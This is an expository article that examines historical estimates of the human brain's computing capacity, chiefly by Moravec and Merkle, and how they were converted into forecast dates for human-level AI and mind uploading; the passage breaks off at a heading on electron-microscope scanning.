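# Estimates of the brain's computing capacity and the dating of mind uploading

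## What uploading requires, and how a brain estimate becomes a date

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is the hypothetical copying of a particular brain into a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes it as scanning the structure of one brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original did. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Starting in the late 1980s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and used the falling price of computers to predict when a machine would match it. Forecasters used such estimates to predict both when people could upload and when de novo AI,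 which engineers program or train without copying any brain, would reach human level.

Chalmers (2014) describes three forms of uploading in *Mind Uploading*. In destructive uploading, which many expect to come first, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their interconnections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model of neural behaviour. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons one at a time, learn to reproduce their behaviour and replace them. Nondestructive uploading would need a noninvasive imager fine enough to record the activity of neurons and synapses, and Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of one. He also asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original, which a forecast of computing power does not settle.

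Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

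### A scan, models of the parts, and a computer

Uploading needs a scan of the whole brain, models of the brain's parts, and a computer fast enough to run them together. The scan has to capture the thinnest branches of neurons, which are about 50 nanometres across or less, and can tolerate little damage. Software must then trace each cell through the images, find the connections between cells, identify the cell types, and set the numbers that govern how each part behaves.

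Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that uploading requires a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not a theory of how the brain thinks. The local rules are still hard to work out. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably infer a neuron's function from its structure, and electron microscopy, the usual way of imaging connections, captures little of the molecular detail that determines a synapse's strength. They therefore count recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, alongside mapping structure.

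An estimate of the brain's computing capacity helps to date only the hardware that uploading requires. In the model in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) assumes that an upload also requires advances in scanning and neuroscience, and dates it to when the last of the three arrives. Across 100,000 random scenarios, hardware came last in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With a different series of computer prices, the shares were 32%, 51% and 17%. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the percentages are weak evidence about which requirement will be met last. The model's structure is harder to dispute, and it implies that the date when sufficient hardware arrives is only the earliest date at which an upload could run.

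A computer can perform enough operations per second to simulate a brain and still have too little memory. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs roughly 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern graphics processor can perform, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what such a processor holds. They now regard memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains.

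### Neurons, synapses and firing rates

Most capacity estimates rest on a few facts about nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends signals along a single fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of that effect in one number, the synaptic weight, and much of what neuroscientists call learning consists of changes in these weights.

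A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is less certain; Carlsmith uses 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Firing rates are the least certain. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that. By one calculation Carlsmith cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He uses an average of 0.1 to 1 per second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate then gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

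### Units of computing capacity

Comparing a brain with a computer requires deciding how many machine operations to count for each spike arriving at a synapse. In the simplest model Carlsmith considers, each spike counts as one operation, the addition of a synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Another researcher he cites allows at least 40 operations for the way the effect rises and decays over some 20 milliseconds. Kurzweil allows a thousand in his larger estimate, the one for uploading.

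Machine operations are counted in several units. MIPS are millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one step of a processor's program. FLOP/s are floating-point operations per second, meaning additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of numbers in a format like scientific notation. Kurzweil uses "calculations per second", or cps. In his 1999 estimate, a calculation is whatever one connection between neurons does in one cycle, so the unit is defined by brain activity and then applied to computers.

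Conversions between the units are imprecise. Sandberg and Bostrom compared computers with ratings in both MIPS and FLOP/s. The two rise together, but the ratio between them varies by at least a factor of a hundred from machine to machine, because a processor can be good at arithmetic and mediocre at everything else, or the reverse. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* makes a bolder conversion. It starts from an estimate of how much communication goes on between neurons and applies the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers, which yields 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The result holds only if that ratio is the same in brains and supercomputers, which AI Impacts has not investigated. The comparisons below use "operations per second" as the common measure, but a factor of ten between two authors may be partly a matter of units.

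### Three ways of estimating the brain's capacity

A functional estimate takes the computing power an existing program needs to do the job of one piece of brain tissue and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did from the retina. The scaling is the doubtful step because the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain, which is partly why Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight.

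A structural estimate multiplies the number of neurons or synapses by their rate of activity, as Kurzweil did in 1999. Carlsmith points out that the many published estimates of this kind share the same basic approach and differ mainly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates. Agreement among them is therefore little evidence that the approach is right.

An energy estimate divides the brain's power supply by the energy used by one basic operation. Merkle based the energy per operation on the nerve impulse. Another option is to use the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing the brain's power of about 20 watts by that minimum gives at most some 10^22 irreversible operations per second, though the brain may do far fewer.

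AI Impacts found published estimates of the brain's computing capacity ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The researchers were not all answering the same question. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would suffice to perform the tasks a human brain performs, by any method, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate what it would take to model a particular brain, and the levels of detail their workshop participants favoured require between 10^18 and 10^25.

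### From a capacity to a year

Turning any of these numbers into a date takes one more assumption, that the computing capacity a fixed sum of money buys keeps doubling at a steady interval. After one interval the budget buys twice as much, after two intervals four times as much, and the number of doublings still to wait is the base-2 logarithm of the gap. So:

arrival year = starting year + doubling time × log2(required capacity / capacity the budget buys today)

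"Today" here means the starting year. J. Storrs Hall did this kind of calculation in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, in a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduced. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and 100 firings per second to get 10^17, then divided by ten to get 10^16 because each of the three numbers was a maximum. A top-end personal computer of the time managed about 10^11 operations per second, which was short by a factor of 10^5, or 16.6 doublings. Hall assumed that computers at a given price improve by a factor of 10^2.5 per decade, a doubling every 1.2 years. At that rate, closing the gap takes twenty years, so cheap computing on the scale of the brain arrives in the late 2020s.

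Changing any term in that sum can change the date. If neurons fire once a second on average instead of a hundred times, the requirement falls by a factor of 100 and the date moves eight years earlier. The starting capacity can also change. Two years after the book, Hall noted that graphics processors offered a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500. That was some twenty times his figure for a personal computer, whereas his trend line implied a threefold gain. Part of the jump may come from the change of unit, since his earlier figure counted instructions and the later one counted floating-point operations.

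Budget affects the date in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom date their emulations for a project that spends $1 million on computing. Raising that to $1 billion brings every date forward by about 11 years if prices follow the supercomputers of the period, and by about 19 if they follow ordinary machines. A project could also accept a slow upload. One that runs at a tenth of natural speed needs a tenth of the capacity, which means 3.3 fewer doublings.

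The doubling time matters most when the gap between available and required computing power is large, because the wait is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the time each takes. In price data up to 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found that processing power per dollar grew tenfold in 5.6 years, with 3.5 and 8.7 years as plausible extremes, which correspond to doubling times of about one year and a little over two and a half. If the requirement rises from 10^14 to 10^19 operations per second, roughly from Moravec's estimate for the brain to Kurzweil's larger one, it takes another 16.6 doublings to reach. That delays the date by 17 years at one year per doubling, and by about 42 years at two and a half.

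Sandberg and Bostrom remark that exact numbers are unnecessary because one more power of ten adds only about five years. That is fair for an error of one power of ten, but the published estimates span sixteen powers of ten, or 53 doublings. The dates would spread over 53 years if computing capacity doubled every year, and over 133 years if it doubled every two and a half years.

Steady doubling cannot continue forever, because physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Sandberg therefore fitted S-shaped curves to the price data instead of assuming a constant doubling time. In a fifth of his scenarios, the curve flattens before any project can afford the hardware. With an older series of prices, this happens in 51% of them. The formula above cannot produce that outcome, because with a fixed doubling time it gives a year for any requirement, however large.

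## Moravec: scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec worked for decades on robot vision, so he knew how many instructions a computer needs to find an edge or a movement in an image. The human retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does much the same job. He compared the two to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nerve tissue, then scaled this up to the whole brain and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

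Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from what the retina sends to the brain. The retina has about 100 million neurons of five kinds, but its results leave the eye through only a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec treats each ganglion cell as a detector that reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a comparable video image. So:

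1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec takes to be about 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina does, then:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

This is a functional estimate. The vision program has to produce the same kind of output as the retina, but it doesn't model the light-sensitive cells or the layers of cells between them and the ganglion cells. The estimate allows very little computation per neuron, since 10^9 instructions per second spread over all 100 million neurons in the retina is ten instructions per neuron per second.

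The figure of 100 instructions is approximate. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), gives "at least 100". Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, gives "a few hundred", which would make the retina equivalent to several thousand MIPS instead of one thousand. If each ganglion cell's output is richer than a single edge or motion detection, matching it would also take proportionally more computation.

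In the 2000 article, Moravec also explains why he measured the brain by its vision rather than its arithmetic. In the 1950s one computer did the calculations of thousands of clerks, and many AI researchers concluded that the machines they had were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence. Moravec thought arithmetic was a misleading test because brains are so bad at it, with billions of neurons processing only about one digit a second. Animals have been under pressure to see well for hundreds of millions of years, so vision gives a better idea of what nerve tissue can do.

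### Scaling by number, volume or weight

Moravec called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation". By his count, the brain has about 100 billion neurons, a thousand times as many as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons gives 1 million MIPS, or 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of the figure he gets by scaling by volume. Merkle scaled by the number of neurons in his own retina calculation.

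In 2000 Moravec scaled by weight instead. He assigned about 50,000 MIPS to a rat's one-gram brain, which comes to 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain, and he rounded this to "almost 100 million". Scaling by weight gives nearly the same result as scaling by volume because a cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram, so the agreement adds no evidence.

Scaling by volume implies that the average neuron in the brain does a hundred times the work of a neuron in the retina, 1,000 instructions per second instead of ten. Moravec preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. That is a fair reason if a larger neuron has more synapses and combines more signals. But much of the brain's volume is long fibres that carry signals between distant regions, whereas the retina's long fibres lie mostly outside it, in the optic nerve. Scaling by volume may therefore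 exaggerate how much of the brain is comparable to the retina.

The ratio of 100,000 is also hard to get from the measurements he gives. In 1998 he describes a retina "less than a centimeter square" and half a millimetre thick. That is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and dividing 1,500 by 0.05 gives 30,000. For a ratio of 100,000, a retina of that thickness would have to cover only 0.3 square centimetres. In 2000 he describes a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. If the patch is round, its volume is about 0.03 cubic centimetres, giving a ratio of about 48,000. His dimensions fit 30 to 50 million MIPS better than 100 million, but this difference of one or two doublings is smaller than the factor of 6.6 between scaling by number and scaling by volume.

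### The checks from chess and memory

Moravec tested his total against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on 256 special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's speed, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Chess is a strange task for a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to it with one-thirtieth efficiency. On that view, the closeness of the contest supports the estimate.

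But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. One thirtieth is Deep Blue's power divided by the estimate he was checking. If the estimate had been 10^15, the efficiency would have been one three-hundredth, and it's hard to see why that would be less plausible. The check does count against low figures. If the brain's capacity were only the 10^12 that scaling by number gives, Deep Blue would have had three times the capacity of Kasparov's whole brain and still only just beaten him. Even this assumes that a brain and a chess machine get similar results from each operation, and Deep Blue's designers hadn't tried to make it think like a human player.

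Moravec's other check uses the brain's memory, which he places in its synapses. He estimates that there are 100 trillion of them and supposes that each can be in enough different states to store one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Throughout the history of computing, he observes, machines have had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so 100 million megabytes would correspond to 100 million MIPS.

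Moravec's estimates of 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes for the brain match the ratio he finds in computers, about one megabyte per MIPS. The match depends on his guess of one byte per synapse and on brains having the same ratio as computers. Moravec attributes the computer ratio to customers, who buy machines that take a comfortable second or so to run through their memory and spend any extra money on whichever of speed and memory is in short supply. He lists exceptions, such as audio and video processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and automatic data libraries, which have many megabytes per MIPS. If the brain were more like a data library, 1 million MIPS could go with the same 100 million megabytes. He takes the match as a sign that the ratio holds for nervous systems too, so he can't also use the ratio as independent support for the 100 million MIPS.

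### The estimates before 1998

Moravec had made such estimates since the early 1970s, when he was working on stereoscopic vision with a PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 per second. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

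Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, made two estimates, one of them based on vision. He supposed that the visual system applies a thousand layers of simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image ten times a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second, and a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

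Moravec based his other estimate on the brain's structure. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 could manage at most tens of millions of bits per second, so the brain was again equivalent to about a million of them. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so a million of them would execute about 10^12, which agrees with the figure he remembered in 2004. The assumed rate of one change per millisecond is at least a thousand times the average firing rates that later researchers accept.

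John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought that AI lacked ideas more than computing power. In a note from his computer files, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He also suggested that existing computers could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. If McCarthy was right, no hardware trend could date human-level AI, because nobody could predict when the ideas would come.

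In 1976 Moravec expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent hardware within ten years. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, adds that another 15 years should bring it down to the price of a pocket calculator. These dates were much too early, partly because he underestimated the price of computing at the time. From the bulk prices of processors and memory, he reckoned in 1976 that $1,000 bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. By his own account in 1998, $1,000 bought only 1 MIPS in 1990. He had also expected an explosion of cheap processors to cut the price of computing a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. The doubling times he later derived from historical data, two years in the 1970s and 18 months in the 1980s, imply an improvement of about 64-fold over the ten years from 1976, rather than a thousandfold.

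In *Mind Children*, Moravec again started from the retina, and his estimate for the brain came to 10^13 instructions per second. He wrote in 1989 that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, and that he chose "a compromise factor of 10,000". He doesn't defend this factor, which is the midpoint between the two ratios on a logarithmic scale. In 2004 he remembered scaling up "by neuron count", which isn't quite right, because neuron count alone would have given 10^12.

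With 10^13 as the target, the dates moved much later. In 1989 Moravec estimated from past prices that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years, halving every two. A typical desk computer was a million times too weak, a gap of 20 doublings, so he expected a personal computer to reach human capacity in forty years and a supercomputer in a little over twenty. The supercomputers came sooner. Moravec reports that by 2004 several exceeded 10^13 operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. That speed was enough for a human mind by the estimate in *Mind Children*, but only about a tenth of what was needed by the estimate he was using in 2004.

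In his next book, *Robot* (1998), Moravec raised his estimate to 10^14 by scaling up from the retina by volume alone. He also lowered the price he set for the machine from $10,000 to $1,000. Together these changes required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but the date stayed near 2030 because his newer data showed the price of computing falling faster than before.

### From 100 million MIPS to a home computer before 2030

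The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he didn't expect anyone to use such a machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available and physicists needed the computer. He thought humanlike machines would be worth building for ordinary work only once they were cheaper than people, which he expected to happen when the computer serving as the brain cost about $1,000. He therefore dated the arrival of human-level machines by when enough computing power would be available for the price of a home computer.

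Moravec (1998) derived his trend in *Power and Presence* by plotting the computing power per dollar of 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Moravec took the curve as a hint that doubling times would shorten further.

Semiconductor engineers were warning at the time that miniaturisation might end within a decade. Moravec answered that experienced engineers had said the same in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, and that progress had then sped up. He expected existing techniques to last another ten years and yield chips of over 100,000 MIPS, after which components that exploit quantum interference would take over. The earlier false alarm is a reason to discount such warnings, but it doesn't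 show that the new components would work at an affordable price.

To argue that faster hardware would lead to intelligence, Moravec also needed a reason to think that a lack of computing power had been holding AI back. He argued that AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because research budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper, and that programs could do more once they had more computing power. A vision program with 1 MIPS could track a white line, one with 10 MIPS could follow a patch of grey in a complicated scene, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. This is some evidence against McCarthy's view, at least for vision, but Moravec's examples stop at about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he thought a human mind needs.

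By 1998, individual AI programs could use about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS requires a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. If power doubles every 12 months, it reaches that level around 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and every 24 months gives 2033. Moravec's "before 2030" is therefore more cautious than the date implied by the one-year doubling he saw. In Sandberg and Bostrom's price data up to 2008, computing power per dollar doubles about every 20 months, which would give 2027.

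The table repeats the calculation, again from 500 MIPS in 1998, for the different ways of scaling up from the retina.

| Scaling from the retina | MIPS needed | Doubling in 12 months | In 18 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons (× 1,000) | 1 million | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| Compromise of 1989 (× 10,000) | 10 million | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Volume, from the 1998 dimensions (× 30,000) | 30 million | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
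| Volume, as Moravec states it (× 100,000) | 100 million | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |

The hundredfold disagreement about scaling moves the date by 7 to 13 years. Doubling every two years instead of every year moves it by 11 to 18 years. The date also depends on the starting point. The 500 MIPS figure is the computing power AI researchers had, not what $1,000 bought. Moravec says personal computers costing a few thousand dollars exceeded 100 MIPS in 1997. Starting from 100 MIPS in 1998 adds 2.3 doublings and changes the dates in the last row to 2018, 2028 and 2038.

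### What the figure leaves out

If 100 million MIPS can do the work of 100 billion neurons, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec writes that this is "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron", because a real one can fire up to a thousand times a second with precise timing. His estimate is for very efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together, using a million instructions per second for each assembly. The program can use those instructions in any way that produces the right output.

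Writing such a program requires knowing what the assembly does. Vision researchers could replace a piece of retina with 100 instructions because they already knew how to detect edges, and Moravec chose the retina partly because its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain. The builders of a de novo AI don't need to know what any particular assembly does if they can find another program that performs the same tasks. Someone copying a brain can't substitute a different program in this way, because the copy has to reproduce one person's assemblies, including whatever that person has learned. Without a compact description of each assembly, they have to model the neurons inside it.

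Moravec gives no figure for a brain modelled neuron by neuron. As an illustration, if each neuron took a million instructions per second instead of a thousand, the total would rise to 10^17. That is ten more doublings, which at 18 months each would move the date from 2024 to 2039. His date of 2030 is for a machine that does what a human brain can do, and it applies to uploading only if programs that copy a particular brain can be just as efficient.

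### The mind-transfer operation

Moravec described uploading long before the 1998 paper, in a scene he rewrote several times. In the version from *Mind Children*, retold in *After Life*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and rests a hand packed with microscopic instruments on the brain. Magnetic resonance measurements build a three-dimensional chemical map of the first few millimetres of tissue, and antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture" to write a program that models the top layer.

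The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button that makes electrodes override the tissue's signals with the program's. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of tissue and moves on to the next. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the simulation wakes in a new one. The procedure is a gradual upload in Chalmers's sense, and it destroys the brain.

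The 1978 version is more specific about the modelling. The surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons, determines the structure and chemistry of each, and writes a program that simulates "the behavior of the clump as a whole". It occasionally merges several of these programs into an equivalent one that runs more efficiently. *DUALISM THROUGH REDUCTIONISM* (Moravec, 1986) keeps both the clumps and the merging. Moravec thus assumed that a surgeon could measure a clump, reproduce its input and output, and later simplify the program without losing anything that matters to the person. He did not require an upload to keep modelling every neuron separately.

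The merging would bring an upload closer to the efficient programs behind his capacity estimate, but he never works out how much it would save. The patient lies beside a computer "waiting to become a human equivalent", so Moravec gives the upload the same kind of machine as an intelligent robot, with no separate estimate for the copy. After the transfer the patient turns a dial and thinks a thousand times faster. That would require a thousand times the capacity needed for one human mind, which is ten more doublings, or twenty years at the rate he was using in 1989.

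The button test has a weakness too, because it compares signals only over the minutes or hours of an operation. A program could pass and still fail to change with experience as the tissue would have, and the patient might not find out until much later. The operation would also have to be extremely fast. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons in 1978, which makes 400 million clumps, and a surgeon who replaced one every second would need almost thirteen years.

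The 1986 essay also offers alternatives for people put off by surgery. One is a single scan of the whole brain. Another is a portable computer that a person wears for years. It learns to predict their every response and takes over their life when they die. In the terms used by Zanichelli and colleagues, the worn computer would produce a simulation rather than an emulation, because it learns only from behaviour. Moravec still counts it as a transfer, which shows how little he tied uploading to any particular level of detail.

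Later advocates of uploading named the operation after Moravec. The web page *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a surgeon with billions of tiny fingers that monitor every exposed brain cell, and a computer that simulates the cells' activity. Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each cell, but by his own account that is probably too few if the simulation models the cells one by one.

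Moravec puts no date on the operation in any of these versions. The closest he comes is in 1986, when he calls such transfers real possibilities "for the foreseeable future". *After Life* gives dates for other developments: general-purpose robots by about 2000, software that lets a robot rehearse its actions in a simulated world by perhaps 2020, and humanlike intellectual abilities by about 2030. It gives no date for the scanner in the surgeon's hand or for the understanding of neural architecture that the surgeon relies on, and Moravec offers no trend from which to estimate one.

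## Merkle: an energy limit and a budget for scanning the brain

Moravec never gave a price or a date for the scanner in his surgeon's hand. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to estimate both for a scanner built from existing instruments. In 1989 he published a short article on the brain's computing capacity and a long technical report on what it would cost to image a whole human brain with electron microscopes and trace its wiring. Together they cover two of the things an upload needs, the computer and the scan, though neither is a forecast of uploading.

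### Counting synapses and scaling from the retina

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, estimates the brain's capacity by three methods. The simplest is to count synapse operations, meaning nerve impulses that arrive at synapses. He takes roughly 10^15 synapses, each working at about 10 impulses a second:

10^15 synapses × 10 impulses a second = 10^16 synapse operations per second

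He also repeats Moravec's calculation from the retina with slightly different numbers. Each of the million ganglion cells compares the light at one spot with the light around it. Merkle supposes that this takes about 100 additions, close to Moravec's 100 instructions, but that the retina does it 100 times a second where Moravec had assumed ten:

1,000,000 cells × 100 additions × 100 times a second = 10^10 additions per second

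The retina has about 10^8 nerve cells. The textbook Merkle used gave the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times as many. Scaling by that ratio puts the brain's capacity between 10^12 and 10^14 additions per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the estimate is just under 10^13.

Merkle noted that his result agreed well with Moravec's, which at the time was 10^13 operations per second. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates cancel. Moravec had multiplied an estimate of 10^9 operations per second for the retina by 10,000, his compromise figure for the ratio of brain to retina. Merkle's estimate for the retina was ten times higher, but the middle of his range for the ratio was ten times lower.

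### The energy of a nerve impulse

Merkle's new idea was to estimate how much computing the brain's energy supply could support. A nerve impulse travels along an axon because charged sodium atoms rush in through the membrane and change its voltage, and the cell then uses energy to restore the charge. Many axons have a fatty sheath, called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Merkle took one such jump as his basic operation.

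He treated the membrane as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, which each passing impulse discharges. A small gap has 30 square micrometres of membrane and a capacitance of 3 × 10^-13 farads. The millimetre of sheathed axon next to it adds twice as much, for a total of 9 × 10^-13. The voltage driving the sodium inwards is about 0.11 volts. That consists of 60 millivolts across the membrane and the equivalent of another 50 from the higher concentration of sodium outside. The energy stored in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so:

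½ × 9 × 10^-13 farads × (0.11 volts)^2 = about 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump

The brain uses about 25 watts, according to Merkle's source. He reduced this to 10 because a good part of the energy does no useful computing. Then:

10 watts / 5 × 10^-15 joules = 2 × 10^15 jumps of one millimetre per second

Merkle called the result an upper bound because he assumed small gaps and left out axons without a sheath, which use more energy. He thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

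To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which neuroscience textbooks didn't usually give. He guessed it from the time a person takes to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays a signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and beyond. That gives about one synapse per millimetre, so a jump is worth about one synapse operation, and the energy supply allows at most 2 × 10^15 of those per second.

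Merkle concluded that the brain's "raw" computing power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The bottom of that range is the middle of his retina estimate, and the top is the synapse count. But the top is five times his energy bound, which limits the brain to at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Merkle calls the bound "only slightly smaller" than the synapse count and keeps both, which is consistent only if he trusted the bound to no better than a factor of ten.

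### Checking the weak steps

Merkle's estimate from counting synapses holds up worst. His figure of 10^16 is ten to a thousand times too high if Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 is right. At least a factor of ten comes from the firing rate, because Merkle assumes 10 spikes per second and Carlsmith allows an average of no more than 1. Sandberg revisits Merkle's calculation in a blog post, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, and finds that the brain's energy supply allows at most 3.1 spikes per second, about a third of Merkle's rate. He suspects that even this is optimistic.

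His guess of one synapse per millimetre has a different problem, which is that it counts only the synapses a signal crosses one after another. An impulse also spreads into the branches of the axon and reaches many synapses at nearly the same time, so the relevant distance is the spacing of synapses along all those branches. A spacing of one millimetre is inconsistent with Merkle's own numbers. At that spacing, 10^15 synapses would require a billion kilometres of axon. If all of it were as thin as the finest fibres he describes in his scanning report, a tenth of a micrometre across, it would fill nearly eight litres, compared with a brain volume of about 1.35 litres.

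Closer spacing raises the bound, because an impulse reaches more synapses for each millimetre it travels. But fine fibres without a sheath use more energy. Merkle's capacitor formula gives about 2 × 10^-14 joules per millimetre for one that is a tenth of a micrometre across, four times his figure for a sheathed fibre. If synapses sat a hundredth of a millimetre apart on such unsheathed fibres, 10 watts would power 5 × 10^16 synapse operations per second, 25 times his bound. His energy calculation therefore limits the total distance that impulses can travel, but it doesn't reliably limit how many synapses they reach.

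Calculating the energy used at the synapse itself avoids the guess about spacing. Sandberg recounts a calculation from a seminar by Karlheinz Meier, in which one transmission at a synapse uses about 100,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, or 10^-14 joules. Meier gives the synapses about half of the brain's 20 watts, which is enough for 10^15 transmissions a second. That is half of Merkle's bound and the top of Carlsmith's range.

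Merkle's figure of 10 watts for impulses is also doubtful. Sandberg cites a breakdown of the brain's energy use in which spikes take about 13%, or 2.6 watts out of 20, while maintaining neurons and their supporting cells at rest takes 38%. With 2.6 watts for impulses, Merkle's bound falls to about 5 × 10^14. He made large errors in both directions, so his energy estimate ended up near the later figures even though the step from distance to synapses was wrong.

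Merkle expected computers to pass the brain "soon" but gave no year. He had in mind IBM's TF-1, a parallel supercomputer due in 1991 that was expected to perform 10^12 floating-point operations per second and cost around $120 million. In his scanning report he assumes that computing gets a hundred times cheaper every decade. At that rate the same money would buy 10^13 operations per second in 1996 and 10^16 in 2011, so his range alone makes the date uncertain by 15 years.

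He also looked further ahead, to a desktop computer built with nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to assemble machines molecule by molecule. It would perform 10^25 gate operations a second, and he equated it with a billion to a trillion human beings, the result of dividing 10^25 by the two ends of his range for the brain. But a gate operation is a single logic circuit switching once, and adding two numbers takes dozens of them, so the comparison overstates the computer's power.

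### A thousand electron microscopes for three years

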